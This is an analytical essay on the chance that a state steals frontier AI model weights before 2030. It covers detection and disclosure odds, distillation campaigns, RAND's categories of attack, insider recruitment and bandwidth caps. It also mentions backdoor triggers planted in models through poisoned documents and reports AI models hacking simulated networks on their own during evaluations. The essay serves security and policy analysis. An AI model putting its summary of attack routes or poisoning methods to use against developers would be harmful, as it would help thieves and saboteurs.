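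The ministry had answered similar accusations about Kimi K3 in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note on the tension in that reply, in which the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that everyone does it. In the September statement, the ministry complains about the geographic restrictions in US companies' user agreements but doesn't address the fake accounts.

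The argument that distillation is common practice has some merit, because US companies may freely distil openly released Chinese models, but it doesn't justify using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around a seller's terms. The dispute is about how a service was used, and neither government claims that anyone copied model weights.

If anything, the campaigns suggest that these companies did not have stolen weights. Alibaba would have had little reason to run 25,000 fake accounts if it already had a copy of Claude. US agencies were willing to accuse six Chinese companies by name, so I might have expected them to mention a stolen model if they knew of one. I put only modest weight on either argument alone, since an intelligence service could have a copy without sharing it with Alibaba, and the agencies could be protecting their sources.

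### Why silence is weak evidence

The public can know that a state has stolen a model only if the theft is detected, disclosed and convincingly attributed. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a state steals a model before 2030, a 70 per cent chance that such a theft is detected, a 60 per cent chance that a detected theft is disclosed, and an 80 per cent chance that a disclosed theft is convincingly attributed. The chance of a public, attributed case is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 24 per cent.

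These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a person could think theft very likely and a public case unlikely without contradiction. Here, about two thirds of thefts would never lead to a publicly attributed case.

No theft of any kind, attributed or not, has been confirmed so far. How strongly this suggests that none has happened depends only on detection and disclosure, which together give a theft a 42 per cent chance of becoming public. If p is the chance that a theft has already happened, before taking the lack of a confirmed case into account, and q is the chance that it would be public by now, the revised chance is p(1 − q) / (1 − pq). The table applies this formula to several values of p.

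| Chance of a past theft, before considering the silence | If 10% of thefts become public | If 42% do | If 70% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 47% | 37% | 23% |

The lack of any publicly known theft lowers the estimate in every case, but by much less if most thefts stay hidden. Suppose a workshop respondent's estimate was 50 per cent in 2024, and the yearly risk is constant. That estimate should fall to 34 per cent only if the respondent is certain that no theft has occurred. If they know only that no theft has become public, and 42 per cent of thefts become public, their estimate should be about 44 per cent, which includes a roughly 16 per cent chance that a state has already succeeded.

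#### Detection

The best available estimate of detection comes from the ten participants in the second FAR.Labs session, in January 2025. They put the chance that the US government would learn of a theft of weights within a month at 46.9 per cent, though ten guesses are too few to support that precision. By the end of that month, the thief could have been running the model for weeks. The public would probably find out later than the government, whose intelligence agencies might discover a theft by spying on the thief.

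The known cases don't make this look too pessimistic. Microsoft took about seven weeks to notice Russian hackers, Google took more than a year to notice Ding, and Anthropic learned about its contractors from someone else. Hugging Face was much faster and disclosed its breach within days. But somebody eventually discovered all of these cases, so we can't use them to judge undiscovered ones.

Stealing weights could be easier to spot than stealing a few documents, because the file is so large, but harder to spot than distillation, which requires repeated requests that give the developer many chances to notice a pattern.

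The most capable attackers are also the best at hiding, so if a theft requires a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power, the chance of detecting it may be well below 70 per cent. A less skilled state would be more likely to fail, and more likely to leave traces if it succeeded.

#### Disclosure

A company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep it quiet. The news could frighten customers and investors and would alert the thief to the investigation. The government may also ask for silence if it wants to watch the thief or protect the source who revealed the theft.

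US law would not necessarily require a developer to disclose a theft publicly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state government, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not usually have to report that a spy agency had quietly copied its model. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about cyber incidents that materially affect them, but the US attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.

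Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which would include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. This proposal is not law. Private channels for sharing information about incidents are also underdeveloped. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better sharing of information and incident reports second in importance among all the measures they considered, and the paper says the field still has to build trusted systems for this.

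Still, 60 per cent may be too low for some thefts. Employees talk to journalists, as OpenAI found in 2024. Anthropic has publicised distillation campaigns against it, perhaps partly because this supports its case for government help. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing US labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale, so it might be glad to announce that China had stolen a model. It would have less to gain from accusing a friendly country or announcing a theft that embarrassed its own agencies.

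#### Attribution

For the first days after the attack on Hugging Face, the company knew that an AI agent had broken in but not who had sent it. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relays a report that OpenAI waited ten days to tell Hugging Face that its own models were responsible. The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI admitted it, which a foreign intelligence service would be very unlikely to do.

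AI is also weakening one of the clues investigators rely on. They used to suspect a state when an attack was unusually sophisticated. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), sophistication is no longer a reliable guide, because AI has improved every stage of hacking for everyone. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously, and by September 2026 it had seen the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated. The 80 per cent figure for attribution may therefore be too high, at least if attribution means evidence that outsiders can assess, not just an official accusation.

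An accused state would almost certainly deny the theft, probably much as China responded to the distillation accusations. Most people would have no independent way to tell whether the accusation or the denial was true.

### What would show that a theft had occurred?

The most convincing evidence would be the stolen file itself. If investigators found a copy on the thief's computers, or if someone published it, the developer could compare it with the original. An exact copy would have identical weights. A fine-tuned copy would usually have similar weights, because fine-tuning tends to change them only slightly. A distilled model would not match in this way, because its weights come from separate training. A match would prove that someone had copied the weights, but not who had done it.

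A state would probably keep a stolen model secret, so investigators would more often have to rely on the developer's records. A log of a transfer about as large as the model, from a machine that held the weights to one the developer didn't control, would be strong evidence of theft. Evidence that an intruder had reached a machine holding the weights would be weaker, because the intruder might have failed to copy anything or might have taken an encrypted file without the key.

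A company's statement that it has found no evidence of theft is only as reliable as its records. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, a setting on the platforms that contractors used to rate Anthropic's models turned off the filters against biological weapons. It also stopped Anthropic from recording the conversations that the filters would have flagged. Anthropic could still search the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A similar gap in the records of a server that held model weights could permanently hide a theft.

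To show that a state was responsible, investigators would need to link the theft to people or equipment that the state controlled. They might find payments to an insider, orders from an official, or computers that the state's intelligence service had used in earlier operations. A trial would test such evidence best, as it did in Ding's case, but foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial in the US. Without a trial, a detailed statement from the victim, supported by findings from several governments or an independent security firm, would be much stronger evidence than an accusation from one government alone.

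If a foreign model suddenly caught up with the US frontier, that would be weak evidence that its makers had stolen weights. They might instead have distilled another model, learned another developer's secrets or done good research. A Chinese model that identifies itself as Claude is also weak evidence of theft, because it could have learned to do this by training on Claude's answers.

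## What would a state gain from stolen weights?

A government that wants a powerful AI model can already download an open-weight one for free, distil a closed one or build its own. Stolen weights are valuable only for their advantage over the best of those alternatives, and that advantage may be worth far less than the developer spent on training.

### What the thief gets

A state that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model. Frontier training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites a projection that they will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 study of weight security, points out that training also takes huge amounts of data, unpublished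 techniques and scarce talent, so the state saves more than the cost of computing power.

Stealing a model's weights would save China the chips and money needed to train a comparable one. The chips might matter more, because US export controls limit which ones China can buy. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

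A government with its own copy could also use the model unobserved. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models against real targets. With a stolen copy, the attacker could have removed the safeguards and kept the operation private. But open-weight models offer the same privacy, so the only added gain from theft would be the stolen model's greater ability.

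Finally, a state would learn about a rival's systems. Lohn notes that Anthropic didn't let the public try Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. With a copy, a government could also search for inputs that make the model fail, which would be useful if American companies and agencies relied on it. A state could learn much of this without stealing the weights if it gained secret access to the running model, as outsiders did with Mythos Preview in April.

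### How quickly the advantage fades

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gap is about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately and found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for hacking of six to seven months as of October 2026.

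Some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

An average also hides sudden jumps, and a stolen model would be worth most just after one. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest leaps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 still performed significantly below the latest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

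Each of these gaps is the time between two models' releases. If free models catch up g months after a closed model's release, and a thief gets the stolen copy running t months after that release, the thief's advantage lasts g − t months. t is negative if the copy is running before the release.

| When the stolen copy is running | Free models catch up after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
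|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| 6 months after release | None | 1 month | 4 months |

In 2024, Nevo thought a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate now looks too high for general ability, since any government can download a model less than a year behind the frontier.

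Nevo's other point, that a stolen model's ageing matters for some uses and not for others, holds up better. A country competing for economic growth needs a model that is still among the best next year. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out. Hackers could also get lasting results from a few months' use, because they would still have the access they had gained to foreign networks once the model was out of date. They would lose some of that advantage if defenders used the same model, or a newer one, to find and fix the same weaknesses.

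### Why unreleased models are the better target

As the table shows, stealing a model three months before release adds three months to the thief's lead. The alternatives to theft are also worse before release, because outsiders cannot distil or test a model that the company keeps to itself. Epoch AI expects that developers could respond to distillation by reserving their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers. That would make distillation less useful and theft more attractive.

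A developer with an unreleased hacking model may also have a list of the software flaws the model has found. Lohn says AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of new vulnerabilities, which makes the companies even more tempting targets. A spy agency might get more immediate use from the list than from the model, and the list is a much smaller file.

The largest possible gain is faster AI research. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty blog post, Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its owner's AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could use it to build better models and perhaps overtake the victim. Banerjee thinks a model that didn't speed up research might be worth less to a thief.

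A thief with few chips would get less than the fivefold gain, because AI researchers spend much of their computing power on experiments. If waiting for experiments takes up a share e of research time, and the stolen model makes everything else five times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (e + (1 − e)/5). That factor is 2.8 if experiments take 20 per cent of the time, 1.7 if they take half, and 1.2 if they take 80 per cent.

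Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that people who download a model's weights can use the model but not improve on it. That is true of hobbyists but overstated for China, which has capable developers and many chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's contribution to AI research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. If it does, the motive for theft will be much stronger in 2028 or 2029 than it was when the workshop voted.

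### Why not just distil, or steal the secrets?

Distillation does not require breaking into a developer's systems. It also runs on American servers, which leaves China's own chips free for other work, as CNAS notes. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it has significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times and reduced their costs.

Distillation has limits, though. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Models also learn to reason through large-scale trial and error, which a developer copying a model would still have to do for itself. Some abilities may transfer badly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why that model is weak at exploiting software flaws.

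Stolen weights would also make distillation easier. The thief could ask unlimited questions and read the step-by-step reasoning that many US developers hide from customers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Generating that many from a stolen model would cost at most $500,000 at RAND's 2024 upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens. A larger model might cost several times more, which a government could still afford.

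The Cipher Brief suggests that Chinese developers could distill a stolen model's abilities into smaller models that need fewer chips. Distillation would also help hide the theft, because the new models would have different weights and their developers could say they had trained them on publicly available outputs.

Stealing algorithmic secrets is a more serious alternative to stealing weights. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the model's architecture from its weights but little else about how the developer made it. A state that mainly wanted to improve its own future models would therefore do better to steal the developer's methods.

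But secrets also go out of date. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, several other developers had built their own. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A state that stole a method would still need a new training run, which might take three months. Secrets are therefore probably worth more than weights to a country with many chips and engineers, and much less than weights to a country without them. A state could also steal both, since intruders who can reach the weights have probably already found some of the secrets.

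### How many chips would a thief need?

Hacking with a stolen model would take very little computing power. AISI tested models on a simulated company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. A full attempt used up to 100 million tokens and cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 12,000 attempts. Running a model for millions of people, or for thousands of experiments, would take much more computing power.

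| Measure of computing power | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | About 10% of the world total | US: 72% |
| Output of the leading chip designer, 2026 | Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 23 million |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest |

Analysts use the H100, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power. The shares in the first row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain well behind Nvidia until at least 2030, mainly because China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

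ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of those are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, where it would be risky to put a stolen American model. That leaves about 1.8 million inside China. These numbers are very uncertain, partly because smuggled chips may make up a quarter to a third of the total.

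Even the low estimates are far more than a spy agency would need. A shortage of chips would limit what China could do for its economy and its AI research, but it wouldn't stop China or Russia from using a stolen model for espionage.

### What could go wrong for the thief

A theft could damage the thief's diplomatic relations if the victim found out. Banerjee describes how a developer could prove the theft by training its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on any suspicious model. A thief would therefore run a much greater risk of exposure by offering the stolen model itself to the public than by keeping it inside an intelligence agency.

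Besides identifying a model, hidden triggers could make it sabotage its user's work. Lohn mentions research in which as few as 250 documents were enough to plant one, and thinks the Chinese government is well aware of the danger. An agency that let a stolen American model write its software would have to wonder whether a trigger was making the model add flaws. It would have less to fear on tasks where it could check the results, such as hacking, where it could see whether an attack worked.

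The victim and its competitors would also tighten their security after a theft. Banerjee suggests that attackers might therefore have only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if they had many. A state that expected only one chance would have good reason to wait for a model worth using it on. In that case, theft could be quite likely before 2030 even though no state is known to have tried it yet.

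### Which states have the most to gain?

China could do the most with stolen weights, because it has the engineers to study them and the chips to use them widely. It also needs them less than any other rival of the US does, since its own models are only months behind.

Lohn warns Americans not to assume that China shares their fixation on having the best model. Chinese companies compete by giving away models that are cheap and good enough. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 Chinese buyers had not bought the US chips that Washington had recently approved for sale to them. But these policies concern what the public and industry should depend on, and an intelligence agency could use a stolen model without changing any of them. Lohn calls China's incentives mixed, and says they were limited until recently but are growing as models become useful for hacking.

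Russia has no developer close to the frontier and, as Banerjee notes, too few chips to compete with OpenAI in selling AI services. It would want a stolen model for espionage and hacking, which need little computing power. It can also download the best Chinese models. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Kimi K3 is within one generation of the US frontier and that anyone can have its weights. So a theft would advance Russia's abilities by about the same few months as China's. But Russia has less to lose than China if it is caught, because it is already under heavy Western sanctions. Its intelligence service has also already broken into Microsoft's email and kept access for weeks.

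Smaller states have even less use for a frontier model at scale. One might steal a model to sell it. Banerjee guesses that a buyer could pay more than $100 million but doubts that the market is large. Few countries could use the weights, and free models hold down the price. A rich state that buys American chips would also risk losing its supply.

America's allies have mostly lacked a motive to steal weights because they can normally pay for access. A theft would also endanger their intelligence ties with Washington. They would have a motive if the US kept its best models for itself, for example through a lasting version of the 2026 suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

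The US has little reason to steal Chinese models for their abilities, since most of the leading ones are free to download and they trail American models. It would have more reason if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, and Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving that way. American agencies would also want to examine any secret model built for the Chinese military, even a weaker one, to learn what it could do and how it might fail.

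### When theft is worth it

Theft makes sense for a state if pV > c + dR. Here p is the chance of success, V is the value the stolen model adds over the state's best alternative, and c is the cost of the operation. The chance that the victim exposes the thief is d, and R is the harm the state would then suffer from retaliation.

Suppose an operation has a 30 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of exposure, and costs $10 million, which is RAND's figure for a standard operation by a leading state. If the model is worth $300 million more to the thief than a free one, theft pays only if retaliation would cost less than $200 million, which is very little compared with US-China trade. If the model is worth $3 billion more, the limit rises to more than $2.2 billion.

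Governments don't price intelligence precisely, but the example shows why the cost of the operation hardly matters. China would have little reason to steal an ordinary model that had been on sale for several months, but it would have a strong reason to steal an unreleased model that was far better at hacking or could greatly accelerate AI research, if it expected to use the model before others caught up. Russia would also want the hacking model, and the threat of retaliation would deter it less.

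## Could a state succeed against a determined defender?

A capable state that badly wants a model will probably get it, unless the company has prepared for that kind of attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the experts it interviewed claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading power. Others thought SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, would be enough against any attacker.

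These views can't all be right, but there is no public test of a frontier company against a real intelligence service to settle the matter. The available evidence is mostly specialists' estimates and cases of spies stealing from other well-guarded programmes.

### RAND's 38 methods of attack

An attacker needs only one route to the weights, so the company has to block all of them. Even excellent protection against hackers won't stop an engineer who takes a bribe. The table uses RAND's list of 38 attack methods in nine categories. For each class of attacker, it counts the methods in each category that RAND gave a more than 60 per cent chance of success.

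| Category | Methods | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code, usually through software flaws | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Misusing real passwords and accounts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Breaking the system that controls access | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Going around the main defences, for example to a less secure copy | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Intercepting data or reaching isolated networks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
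| Physical access, from planted devices to armed raids | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Compromising suppliers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted staff | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **All methods** | **38** | **13** | **18** | **29** |

At a stricter threshold of 80 per cent, the totals are 2 methods for OC3, 9 for OC4 and 20 for OC5. More than half of the methods that become likely between OC4 and OC5 involve physical access or human intelligence, so a leading power's best operation differs from its routine ones more in its use of burglary and spying than in its hacking.

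States also have advantages in hacking. They collect zero-days, which are software flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo explains that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Three layers of defence may hold against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but they are much less reassuring against an attacker with fifty.

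Intelligence agencies may also know types of attack that nobody else has discovered. Nevo's example is differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking encryption. Academics published it in the late 1980s, but IBM later revealed that it had found the technique in the mid-1970s and that the US National Security Agency already knew about it by then.

### How far to trust the estimates

RAND's scores are structured guesses based on interviews with 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists, 6 people from the security industry, 4 independent AI experts and 2 specialists in insider threats. They gave initial estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them at workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND rounded the results to a five-point scale and calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average.

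Seeing the draft scores may have made the experts agree more. Even so, they disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, so their estimates are least reliable for the two categories that matter most here.

The scores also measure something easier than stealing a model. RAND assumed an average technology company with only SL1 protection and counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A full theft would usually combine several steps against better defences.

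Suppose a theft takes four steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all four is 0.8^4, or 41 per cent. If the attacker has two independent ways of carrying out each step, the chance for each step rises to 96 per cent and the chance for the whole operation to 85 per cent. A long list of methods is therefore valuable even when none is certain to work.

Repeated attempts also improve a state's chances. Under Dean's definition, a company at SL4 has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an OC4 attempt. Fourteen independent attempts would give the attackers a 51 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^14). Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the company and a defence that stops one attack may stop the next. But a state that can run more than 100 such operations a year could still try again after a failure.

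### What spies have taken before

During the Second World War, the US Army guarded the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, with fences, background checks and censorship of the mail. Historians have nevertheless identified four Soviet spies there: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs, a senior physicist, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy.

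Fuchs confessed only in January 1950. Hall's spying became widely known in the 1990s, and historians identified Seborer in 2019. In 1945, the number of spies caught would have made the laboratory seem much more secure than it was.

The F-35 fighter jet is a more recent example. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had got in through contractors' networks and copied several terabytes of data about the jet's design and electronics. That is about as much data as a frontier model's weights. Officials told the newspaper that the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection, and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said it knew of no breach of classified information. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data from American contractors.

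The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, shows how much access a state can gain by compromising a single supplier. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used program. According to Nevo, 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates, and the hackers singled out more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The hackers had undetected access for about 14 months.

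These cases show that money, guards and military secrecy don't reliably keep a leading intelligence service out. But we can't tell from them how often such services succeed, because failed operations rarely become famous and the most successful ones may still be secret.

Los Alamos also differs from an AI company in two ways. Fuchs could carry the important ideas in his head, but nobody can memorise a model's weights, so the case is a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets than to the theft of weights. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb, whereas a state with stolen weights needs only suitable computers.

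A company can keep its weights in a few places, whereas the F-35 data were spread across many contractors. But an aircraft manufacturer can disconnect its most sensitive files from the internet, and an AI company can't do that with a model it sells online. A private employer also usually can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as the wartime army did. The weights should be easier to guard than a bomb design in some respects, but the company guarding them has fewer powers than the army had.

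### How many people could hand over the weights?

Dean assumed that in late 2024 around 1,000 employees at a leading US company could interact with model weights in their daily research. Dean also assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the people with access to a company's most valuable secrets, or five in a group of 1,000, were spies or were leaking under coercion. This is roughly the rate among the 1,000 most important people on the wartime atomic project.

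The four known spies at Los Alamos make 0.5 per cent a believable but imprecise figure. Greenglass was a machinist and might not have been among the 1,000 most important people, and there may have been other, unidentified spies.

Answers to the January 2025 poll's question about 200 carefully chosen researchers imply lower rates. The ten respondents put the chance that at least one researcher would be a spy or coerced at 51 per cent for a US government project and 32 per cent for a Chinese one. If each researcher is equally and independently likely to be compromised, that implies a chance of 0.36 per cent per researcher in the US project and 0.19 per cent in the Chinese one.

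Nevo makes the same argument with a more pessimistic number. If a chief executive is 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees who can read the full weights, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The table applies each of these rates to groups of different sizes.

| Chance that any one person is compromised | 10 people | 50 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
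|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (poll, Chinese project) | 2% | 9% | 32% | 85% |
| 0.36% (poll, US project) | 4% | 16% | 51% | 97% |
| 0.5% (Dean) | 5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% (Nevo's example) | 18% | 64% | 98% | Almost 100% |

If 1,000 people have access, at least one of them is very likely to be compromised even at the lowest rate, while with ten people the likelihood depends heavily on the rate. A company can greatly lower its risk by reducing the number of people with access, even if it doesn't know how many of its staff are compromised.

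None of these percentages is the chance of theft. A spy who can ask a model questions, or run experiments on it through restricted software, may be unable to copy the model file. A spy may also prefer to steal algorithmic secrets instead of the model. The poll's rates could be too low for a private company, because respondents imagined a government project that had screened its researchers for spies.

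The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A foreign service would look for employees with money troubles, relatives it could threaten or beliefs it could exploit, rather than approach people at random. Nevo thinks recruiters often tell people a story that makes helping seem right. For example, an employee who wants AI companies to be more open might believe the file was going to a journalist.

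Some insiders spy out of political conviction. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who opposed American policy in Central America, worked for Cuba from 1985 to 2001. Cuba has far fewer resources than China, which suggests that a state can run a very damaging insider without a top-class hacking operation.

RAND gave bribery and extortion a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success for both OC3 and OC4, and more than 80 per cent for OC5. It rated placing a loyal candidate in a job as less likely to succeed for OC3 (no more than 20 per cent) and OC4 (40 to 60 per cent), but again gave OC5 more than 80 per cent. Participants in the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence highly feasible even for amateurs, but they were rating the theft of algorithmic secrets, which can leak in a casual conversation.

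### Does the size of the file protect it?

Copying a model's weights over a network takes 8S/r seconds, where S is the file size in bytes and r is the connection speed in bits per second. To copy 10 terabytes in two months, a thief needs about 15 megabits per second, which an ordinary home broadband connection can handle. If the company caps outgoing data at a tenth of that speed, the same theft takes 20 months.

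| Speed of copying | 0.5 terabytes | 2 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 1 hour | 4 hours | 22 hours |
| 15 megabits per second | 3 days | 12 days | 2 months |
| 1.5 megabits per second | 1 month | 4 months | 20 months |
| 0.15 megabits per second | 10 months | 3.4 years | 17 years |

A cap on how fast data can leave the company's servers can be useful even if it doesn't make theft impossible. Freely downloadable models catch up with closed ones within about four to ten months, so a copy that takes 20 months to complete will usually be worth little by the time the thief can run it. A slow theft also gives the company more time to detect it.

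The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such bandwidth caps. Some thought the caps would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. How much a cap disrupts legitimate use probably depends on what the model is doing. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.5 megabits per second is enough for about 47,000 tokens a second. If each conversation uses 50 tokens a second, the cap allows fewer than 1,000 conversations at once.

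A company with millions of users must send out far more data than that. It could cap each machine separately, but the limits would add up across thousands of machines, and a theft might be hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Unreleased models are the ones a state would most want to steal, and a tight cap is much more practical for them because they have few users and need to send out little data.

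The protection weakens if the file shrinks. Developers can store weights less precisely, which makes the file several times smaller with some loss of quality, and future models may need fewer weights for the same ability. The table shows that the 1.5-megabit cap would delay the theft of a half-terabyte file by only a month. If a model is a modified version of one the thief already has, the thief may need to steal only the changes.

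The speed cap is also less effective against a patient attacker. RAND says most operations by advanced hacking groups go on for years before being discovered. In their 14 months, the SolarWinds hackers could have copied about seven terabytes at the capped speed. That is more than three times Dean's estimate of the size of a frontier model in 2025, though less than the 10 terabytes in this example.

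A cap on network traffic is a useful defence against one common way of taking the weights, but it does not stop someone from walking out with a storage device or stealing a less secure copy from a supplier. An intruder who gains control of the equipment that enforces the cap can remove it. The cap also does not protect algorithmic secrets or prevent distillation, since neither stealing secrets nor distilling a model requires copying the weights.

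### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

RAND made its estimates before AI models could carry out long attacks on their own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute, which built the test, reported that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

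By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had given the network stronger security controls and had not deliberately left a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

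GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. That record alone is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but it is still a large improvement in eight months. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Cost would therefore not limit how many times a state could try.

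The test was easier than a real theft in important ways. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real company could notice the intruder and shut it out. A setup error gave the models a head start, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The simulation also provides little evidence about how a model would get terabytes of weights past a cap on outgoing data.

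Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, tested the model on real software and hardware and found clearer limits. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Some systems therefore still resist today's best models, but the improvement between the two models gives little reason to expect this to last until 2030.

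A state that wants to use such a model would have trouble getting full access to one, because the best hacking models belong to the companies it would want to steal from, and the public versions have safeguards. But if open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, anyone will be able to download one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. That would be two and a half years before the workshop's deadline, though the companies would have newer models to defend themselves with by then.

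AI models' cyber capabilities are growing fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured in human working time, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Another three years at that pace would increase it about 200-fold. The trend could slow, but it would have to slow a lot to leave attackers in 2029 with tools no better than today's.

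#### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, and each flaw they fix is one that a state can no longer use as a zero-day. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

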